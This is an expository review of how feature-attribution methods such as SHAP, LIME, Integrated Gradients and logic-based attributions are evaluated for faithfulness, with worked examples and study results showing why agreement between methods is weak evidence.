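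In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) test attribution methods by adding a constant shift to the input data in a way that has no effect on the model. They find that many methods change their attributions anyway. They argue that a reliable method must satisfy "input invariance", meaning that it responds to transformations of the input only as the model does.

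If every input to a neural network shifts by m, replacing the first layer's biases b₁ with b₁ − W₁m leaves all the hidden units' values unchanged. The slopes aᵢ don't change either, so the plain gradient passes the test of giving the same attributions before and after the shift. Gradient times input fails, because aᵢxᵢ becomes aᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ). Integrated Gradients and SHAP pass if their baseline moves with the data, but not if it stays at zero.

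Slope times value can still be useful despite this test, but the choice of zero needs a reason. In Spambase, many features are word frequencies, so a raw value of zero means that the word is absent and contributes nothing. After standardisation, zero means an average frequency, so the absence of a common spam word can count as evidence against spam. Both scores are exact, but readers need to know which zero the analyst used.

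### Adding the same function to every logit

Another objection, raised by Srinivas and Fleuret in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), is that adding any function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits changes the gradient of each logit but not the probabilities. The training loss and its gradients don't change either.

For example, let the logits for two classes be 2x₁ + x₂ and 0. At the input (1, 1), the contributions to the first logit are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged for every input, but the contributions become 2 and 6, so x₂ ranks first. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could produce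 models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

Training does not remove this ambiguity. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the gradients with respect to the logits add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes at its random starting value. Part of each logit's slope comes from those starting weights and does not affect the predictions. The objection applies to RENTT's scores for classifiers because they explain logits.

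It does not apply to Re3's probability contributions. Re3 multiplies the logit contributions by the softmax Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each probability with respect to each logit. For feature i and predicted class c, this gives

p_c · (a_c − Σ p_k a_k) · xᵢ

where p_k is the probability of class k, a_k is the slope of that class's logit for feature i, and the sum runs over all classes. If g adds γ to every slope, a_c rises by γ. The weighted average Σ p_k a_k also rises by γ, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two changes cancel.

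### Why confident predictions barely count

The Jacobian removes the ambiguity, but it is also the source of the weighting by confidence in Re3's global scores. For any number of classes, the same expression equals

p_c(1 − p_c) · (a_c − ā) · xᵢ

where ā is the average slope of the other classes' logits, weighted by their probabilities. With two classes, ā is simply the other logit's slope. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

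This weighting can reverse a global ranking. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 e-mails with p = 0.99, and feature A contributes 4.6 to the logit difference in each. In the other ten, p is 0.6 and feature B contributes 3.0, which other features largely offset. Averaged over all 100 e-mails, A contributes 4.14 to the logit difference and B contributes 0.30. The average contributions to the probability are 0.041 for A and 0.072 for B, so B ranks first even though it contributed to only 10 of the 100 predictions.

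Networks are often this confident. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) trained ReLU networks on three simulated classification tasks, and their average confidence was at least 0.98 on each. Confidence averaged about 0.99 for correct predictions and about 0.94 for wrong ones. At these levels, a wrong prediction would get five to eight times the weight of a correct one in a global average of probability contributions.

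Explaining the difference between two logits also cancels g and avoids the weighting. With two classes, this difference is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With more classes, the analyst has to choose which class to compare with the predicted one.

### Models with known importances

In some simple models, the log odds are a sum of one term per feature. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses these terms as the true importances. In logistic regression, each term is the feature's weight times its value. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and each term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

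They explained the log odds of both models on 20 tabular datasets, using 5,000 samples each for LIME and KernelSHAP. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the attributions and the true terms, ranked by absolute size, under three ways of scaling the inputs. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and robust scaling typically uses the median and the interquartile range.

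| Scaling | LIME, logistic regression | SHAP, logistic regression | LIME, naive Bayes | SHAP, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Min-max | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Robust | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave open why scaling matters so much more for logistic regression. The reason is probably that each scaling method puts zero in a different place, which changes weight times value and therefore the reference itself. The naive Bayes terms compare two probability densities at the same point, and their ratio stays the same when a feature's scale shifts or stretches.

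The low correlations for SHAP are weaker evidence against it than they look. For a linear function of standardised numerical features, a feature's Shapley value relative to the training mean is exactly its weight times its value. Local permutation importance, a third method in the study, replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output, which gives a score of the same size. Both methods should therefore have matched the reference perfectly on Spambase, where all the features are numerical. For logistic regression, however, the correlation was 0.24 for SHAP and 0.55 for local permutation importance. The background data or the software's settings probably differed from what the theory assumes.

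In a test that adjusted for the baseline, SHAP did far better. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models that add up separate functions, each of one feature or a small group of features. Some were neural networks and others were generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves. On three tabular datasets about housing, crime and credit, the cosine distance between SHAP's scores and the true contributions was at most 0.003, where 0 means the two are proportional. LIME's distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

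This is the best evidence here that SHAP can recover what a model computes, but the test was lenient in two ways. Carmichael and Scheirer added each true contribution's average back to SHAP's scores, which users can't do without knowing the true contributions. They also compared only the total for each group of interacting features, so the test didn't check how SHAP divides credit within a group. Across 2,000 synthetic models, errors for all the methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction.

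Katakam used the function that generated the data as the reference for feature importance. Each simulated dataset had 20 features and three classes, and the networks had four hidden layers. On the linear task, the Spearman correlation with the true scores was 0.70 for LIME, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.52 for gradient times input. On a task with interactions, it was 0.23 for LIME, 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for gradient times input. Gradient times input had the lowest correlation of all the methods on the linear task, although it describes the network's local formula exactly.

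An exact attribution can differ from the "true" importances because the network and the data-generating function are different functions. Katakam's labels depend only on which of three class scores is largest. Adding the same function to all three scores would change the "true" importances without changing any label, so no network could learn those importances from the data. The networks also reached 100% training accuracy on noisy labels in the nonlinear tasks, which suggests that they memorised noise. If they used irrelevant features to do so, an attribution that credits those features is accurate.

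### References based on logic

Logic-based methods explain a prediction with abductive explanations. Each is a set of features that, held at their current values, guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. Yu and colleagues define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of these sets that contain it.

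Suppose a bank approves a loan at 4 points or more, and an applicant has three features worth 3, 2 and 2 points. Any two features guarantee approval even if the third drops to zero, but no single feature does, so each pair is a minimal set. Each feature appears in two of the three minimal sets and therefore scores 2/3. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values of the points are 3, 2 and 2, but those of the decision, coded as 0 or 1, are 1/3 each. The minimal-set scores disagree with the first Shapley values here because they explain the decision instead of the points.

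Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with formal feature attribution, mainly on boosted trees rather than neural networks. Across 11 tabular datasets, the Kendall correlation with formal feature attribution ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, and both averages were close to zero. On images of 10 by 10 pixels, SHAP's correlations were higher, at 0.24 to 0.48, while LIME's were all negative.

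Yu and colleagues also tested logistic regression on two software defect datasets, where the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.05. LIME and SHAP should have little trouble approximating such a simple model, so the correlations are probably low more because the methods measure different things than because the approximation is poor. They acknowledge that the logical guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur in practice. A feature can therefore look necessary only because of those unrealistic combinations.

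Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep Shapley's formula but change the payoff. In their tool, nuSHAP, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. They argue that SHAP's usual payoff, the expected output, can mislead. One of their examples has two binary features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
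| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At (1, 1), fixing x₁ alone guarantees the output, whatever the value of x₂. SHAP nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues call this a flaw. A defender of Shapley values can reply that they correctly measure how each feature moves the expected output away from the average. The expected output does rise by 0.5 when we know only that x₂ = 1. The logic-based score would give x₁ all the credit without showing whether it raised or lowered the output. But a reader who takes SHAP's zero to mean "irrelevant" would be wrong about this model.

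Létoffé and colleagues also give a version with continuous features, in which the output near (1, 1) is x₁. Multiplying slope by value there gives all the credit to x₁, which agrees with the logic-based score but not with SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 MNIST images. The models were logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a convolutional network. They measured rank-biased overlap (RBO) over the top five features, with p = 0.5, and concluded that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

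The paper's results support this for MNIST but not for all the tabular datasets. The next table shows four of the datasets, with the RBO that random rankings would produce. Because the RBO sum stops after at most five features, a perfect match scores 0.94 on Iris and 0.97 on the others. The ranges in the table cover both signed and absolute SHAP scores.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean RBO | Expected by chance |
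|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 (a logic puzzle) | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| Spambase | k-nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the other seven datasets, the mean RBO ranged from 0.05 to 0.53. The MNIST result may also partly reflect how nuSHAP works. In these experiments, nuSHAP checked each guarantee only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled. A set of pixels can therefore pass even if a counterexample exists outside the sample, which covers only a tiny share of the possible images.

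### Features with no connection to the output

A feature that cannot affect the output should score zero under any of these definitions. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) uses this as a test on spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. The networks classify MNIST digits with one hidden layer, and their weights are limited to {0, 1} or {−1, 0, 1}. Some pixels have a weight of 0 to every hidden unit, so they cannot influence the prediction.

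Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP score exceeded a threshold in either direction. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. That figure is an average over three sample sizes:

| Samples | Relevant pixels with no connection | Mean computation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38 seconds |
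| 1,000,000 | 37% | 174 seconds |

Exact Shapley values would pass this test, because a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. The errors come from estimation rather than the definition, and they shrink as the sample grows. But even with a million samples, more than a third of the selected pixels could not have had any influence, which is a serious practical failure. Exact slopes would also be zero for these pixels, but they would be little help in a spiking network. Its units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, even for the pixels that matter.

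### The question behind each reference

| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Slope of a logit difference | How would a tiny change in this feature shift the balance between two classes? |
| Slope times value | How much does this feature add to the local formula, counting from the chosen zero? |
| Re3's probability contribution | What is that amount in units of probability, to a first approximation? |
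| Shapley value of the output | How far does this feature move the output from the baseline, averaged over all orders of adding features? |
| Formal feature attribution | What share of the minimal guarantees of this decision include this feature? |
| nuSHAP | If features become fixed in random order, how often does this one complete a guarantee? |
| Data-generating function | How much did this feature influence the process that produced the labels? |

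The choice matters most when someone wants to rule a feature out. Suppose an auditor asks whether an applicant's sex could have affected a loan decision. A slope of zero doesn't rule this out, because sex may matter in the next linear region. A Shapley value of zero doesn't either, because opposite effects can cancel. A formal attribution of zero, computed on the whole model, shows that sex is not in any minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision. But sex could still have an indirect influence through features that correlate with it, such as occupation.

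## Does agreement show that an attribution is faithful?

Agreement alone doesn't show that an attribution is faithful, because measuring it involves comparing two attributions with each other, not with the model. Two methods can make the same mistake, and two faithful attributions can rank features differently if they describe different aspects of the model. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness when each method does better than chance and the methods make their errors independently.

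### Tests of faithfulness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be plausible to a person without being faithful. For example, if a classifier of film reviews relies on their length, a heat map that highlights the word "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful.

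Deletion tests replace the top-ranked features with a baseline or random values and measure how much the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's score when the top features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top features remain, so lower is better. Infidelity, a related measure, uses the attribution scores rather than just their ranking. It perturbs the input, uses the scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared errors.

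Deletion creates inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, so the output may change even if the deleted features didn't matter. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by deleting the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and training a new network on what is left. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the attribution identified important features. Neely and colleagues note that gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings on this test.

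However, ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose a network uses x₁ and ignores x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁. A faithful attribution ranks x₁ first. But if ROAR removes x₁, the retrained network can use x₂ instead without losing accuracy, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a weight randomisation test, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution. If the attribution barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. A large change is only weak evidence that the attribution is faithful, because an attribution can respond to the weights and still be wrong.

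An edge detector would fail this test because it finds outlines in an image without using the network. Yet in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) found that LIME was the only method that did not surpass an edge detector on a deletion test with image classifiers. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that an attribution depends on the network.

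### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues build a model where three of these measures each favour a different attribution. The model has four features that can be on or off, and its output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

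| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is computed here by switching off one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists the four individual effects gets a perfect infidelity score. But because of interactions, removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, although their individual effects add up to only 3. The attribution with the best infidelity and the one with the best comprehensiveness have a Spearman correlation of −0.6.

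According to Shanklin and colleagues, such conflicts are not measurement errors. They write eight tests in a common form and show that the tests differ in which inputs they compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open because a reader can take a list of scores as a prediction of how the output will change, as an order of importance, or as a way to select a few features. Once the intended use determines which reading applies, the test has a definite answer.

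### Which method is the yardstick?

Barua and colleagues present Re3's consistency with existing explanation methods as one of its merits. Sun and colleagues instead treat the exact attribution as the truth and count LIME's and SHAP's differences from it as errors, as do Monke and colleagues.

These inferences can't both be valid, because a correlation is symmetric. LIME's Spearman correlation of 0.48 with Re3 on Spambase counts against whichever method isn't taken as the reference. Using LIME to validate Re3 and then Re3 to judge LIME would be circular.

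Even if one true ranking exists, the correlation between two methods is weak evidence of how close either is to it. If two rankings each have a Spearman correlation of c with the truth, where c is positive, their correlation with each other is at least 2c² − 1. LIME and Re3 have a correlation of 0.48, so their correlations with the truth can't both exceed 0.86, but we can't tell which one is lower. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that either method is accurate, since two identical rankings can both be unrelated to the truth.

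Re3's formula doesn't need to be confirmed by LIME or SHAP, and they can't determine how the output should be divided among the features, because each is built on its own assumptions about that. Which method looks wrong can also depend on which one is used as the reference. For one COMPAS defendant, Yu and colleagues found that LIME and their logic-based attribution both ranked the attribute "Asian" first, while SHAP gave it very little weight.

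Neely and colleagues trace the practice of evaluating explanations by agreement to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who argued against using attention weights as explanations. These weights control how much a text model draws on each word. Jain and Wallace based their argument partly on the weights' weak correlation with gradient times input and with the effects of deleting single words. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that their methods had made attention more faithful.

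Neely and colleagues object that using agreement to measure quality assumes there is a single ideal ranking and that methods are worse the further their rankings are from it. Many rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complex model. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which word matters more. In their experiments, the methods agreed little with one another and even less with attention (average Kendall correlation 0.17). If agreement measured quality, at most one of the methods could be close to the ideal. They reject that assumption and conclude that, without a true ranking, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

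When a true ranking exists, rank correlation with it is a legitimate score. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had a true ranking because their models were sums of known terms. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) compares a fast estimator with exact Shapley values, or with Shapley sampling run until it converges when the exact calculation would take too much computation. A high correlation in this comparison shows that the estimator is accurate, because both methods are meant to compute Shapley values, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are the right explanation.

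### Agreement without faithfulness

A shared baseline can make methods agree on a misleading answer. Suppose a network recognises the digit 3 partly by the absence of the left-hand strokes that would turn it into an 8. Let x₁ be the brightness of a pixel on the left, x₂ that of a pixel on the digit itself, and

f = −x₁ + 0.2x₂

the score for the digit 3. In an image of a 3, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. With a black baseline, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the version of LIME that switches features to zero all give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.2. Yet brightening the left-hand pixel would lower the output by 1, five times as much as darkening the other pixel. The four methods agree perfectly because none of them changes a pixel that is already black.

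LIME and SHAP can share errors as well as a baseline. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, LIME's scores on tabular data depend only on the model's outputs after different sets of features are removed. SHAP's scores depend on the same kind of outputs, so unrealistic inputs can mislead both methods in the same way. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP both tended to rank a word that contributed nothing as the most relevant.

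An explanation method can also make models seem to rely on the same features when they don't. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) explained 27 similarly accurate tree-based models of wine quality. LIME gave almost every pair of models the same top feature, but the Spearman correlation between its scores and the measured effects of perturbing each feature was only 0.31. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature dominates in all the models or LIME makes different models look alike. Disagreements were no more reliable, because when SHAP gave two of these models different top features, each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was in only 34% of cases.

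Researchers can also raise agreement deliberately, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did by penalizing low correlation between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients while training networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. On unseen examples from housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not use, the share rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. In a test on electricity data, raising agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

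Retraining changed the networks but kept the attribution methods the same, so high agreement on a retrained network doesn't make the attributions for the original network any more faithful. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* similarly raised agreement on text models by regularising them. It also obtained higher agreement scores by replacing Kendall correlation with Pearson correlation, which doesn't change the explanations.

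Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the attributions had become meaningless by adding random features to the electricity data. LIME placed at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training with the penalty. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. The attributions could still separate useless features from useful ones, but this doesn't test whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

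The penalty also made the networks more nearly linear, but that doesn't seem to explain the agreement. When Schwarzschild and colleagues produced a similar increase in linearity with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, agreement barely improved.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show together

Using SHAP to check Integrated Gradients has a more basic limitation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods can do no better than guessing at questions about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would improve the chance of a loan. This is true even when the methods agree.

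The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the model class can combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

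Under these assumptions, choose any local behaviour and any score for the feature. The class then contains a model that behaves that way near the input and receives exactly that score from every complete and linear method. Two functions of one feature show the idea, with baseline 0 and input 1:

g(x) = x

h(x) = 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature a score of 1 for both. Near the input, however, g has a slope of 1 and h has a slope of −2, so a small increase in the feature raises g and lowers h. Comparing SHAP with Integrated Gradients can't reveal this difference, because the two methods must agree on each function.

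Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses only the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity (the rate at which it correctly detects one behaviour) and specificity (the rate at which it correctly rules that behaviour out) add up to no more than 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random guessing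 on images.

In both g and h, SHAP correctly attributes the whole rise from the baseline to the feature. The mistake is to infer from that number what a small change at the input would do. The gradient is right about this for a small enough change but can fail for larger ones, where Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In their example, if the output can't change too quickly, about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

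### Faithful attributions that disagree

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues test this proposal on an imaginary applicant with a short credit history and a high balance relative to the credit limit. Together, these two factors raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

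The Shapley values split the joint effect of the credit history and the balance into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications instead. But correcting either the credit history or the balance would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting any other factor, so a ranking by the effect of one correction puts those two first. Both rankings describe the model accurately, but their top-two lists have no feature in common. Shapley values divide responsibility for the score among the features, while the other ranking shows which single correction would help most.

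Neither ranking suits every case. If the model instead applied the same penalty whether one or both of two factors were bad, and both were bad, correcting only one would not change the output. A ranking by single corrections would then give both factors zero.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) found a similar disagreement in real data. Its models predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface transport. For a shipment of rapid tests to Nigeria, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive score in most of the six models, while LIME gave it a negative one. The paper points out that these results don't contradict each other, because SHAP measures a contribution and LIME measures a slope.

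Explanations can also disagree and still score similarly on faithfulness tests. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and to score each word's importance. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which removes one word at a time. The table shows the results when ChatGPT gave its prediction before its explanation.

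| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 |

No method clearly scored best across the study's five faithfulness measures, yet every pair of explanations disagreed strongly. Several different rankings may have been equally faithful. Huang and colleagues suggest two other possibilities: the tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may have missed a much better explanation.

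Some evidence suggests that the tests are weak. ChatGPT's stated confidence often didn't change when a single word was removed, and for all three methods the importance scores had almost no correlation with the effects of removing words. The table also has no random ranking for comparison. The study therefore shows that similar test scores don't imply agreement, but it is weak evidence that the explanations were equally faithful.

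### When agreement counts as evidence

Rieger and Hansen make the case for combining methods. They assume that a true explanation exists and that each method estimates it with some error. For squared errors,

average error of the methods = error of their average + disagreement

where disagreement is the methods' average squared distance from their own average. Suppose a feature's true score is 5 and two methods give it 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average score, 6, has an error of 1, and the disagreement is 4. If both methods give 8, the disagreement is zero, but the average still has an error of 9.

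The averaged attribution is therefore never worse than the individual methods are on average, although it can be worse than the best one. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) extends this guarantee to weighted averages, with weights chosen to improve a given property, such as stability under small changes to the input.

In Rieger and Hansen's deletion test on five image classifiers, the average of five gradient-based methods matched or beat the best single method every time. On ResNet101, the average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method and 67.6 for LIME. They also tried giving less weight to parts of the image on which the methods disagreed, which added between 0 and 0.5 points to the plain average's score. This is only weak evidence that agreement provides little extra information, because they had added a large constant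 to the measure of disagreement, which kept it from affecting the weights much.

Balfaqih and Arief provide evidence that LIME and SHAP can each find features that a model uses. They replaced the top five of 47 features with their training averages and measured the average change in the predicted probability of air transport across six models.

| Ranking | Average change in probability | Predictions reversed |
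|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Most of the features are yes/no indicators, which can't take an average value, so Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were similar to those in the first test, at 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random rankings. The study measured agreement between models but not between LIME and SHAP, so it doesn't show directly whether features chosen by both methods matter more than features chosen by one.

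Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that a feature is important when their errors are independent. Suppose five of 47 features are important, and each method's top five contains on average three of them and two of the other 42. A feature in one method's top five then has a 60% chance of being important. For a feature in both top fives, the chance rises to 95% if the methods make their errors independently, but stays at 60% if they always make the same errors.

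LIME and SHAP fall between these extremes. Their sampling errors are independent if they use separate random samples, but errors caused by a shared baseline or by unrealistic inputs are not independent. A match between SHAP and an exact attribution can be stronger evidence, because the exact method uses only the network's formula at the real input. But if both measure contributions from the same zero point, they can still share the error in the digit 3 example.

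Agreement is most informative when two calculations should, in theory, give the same answer. Balfaqih and Arief wrote their own KernelSHAP code and compared its results for logistic regression with those from the exact formula for a linear model. The correlation was 1.000 and no score differed by more than 0.000005, which is strong evidence that the code calculates SHAP values correctly.
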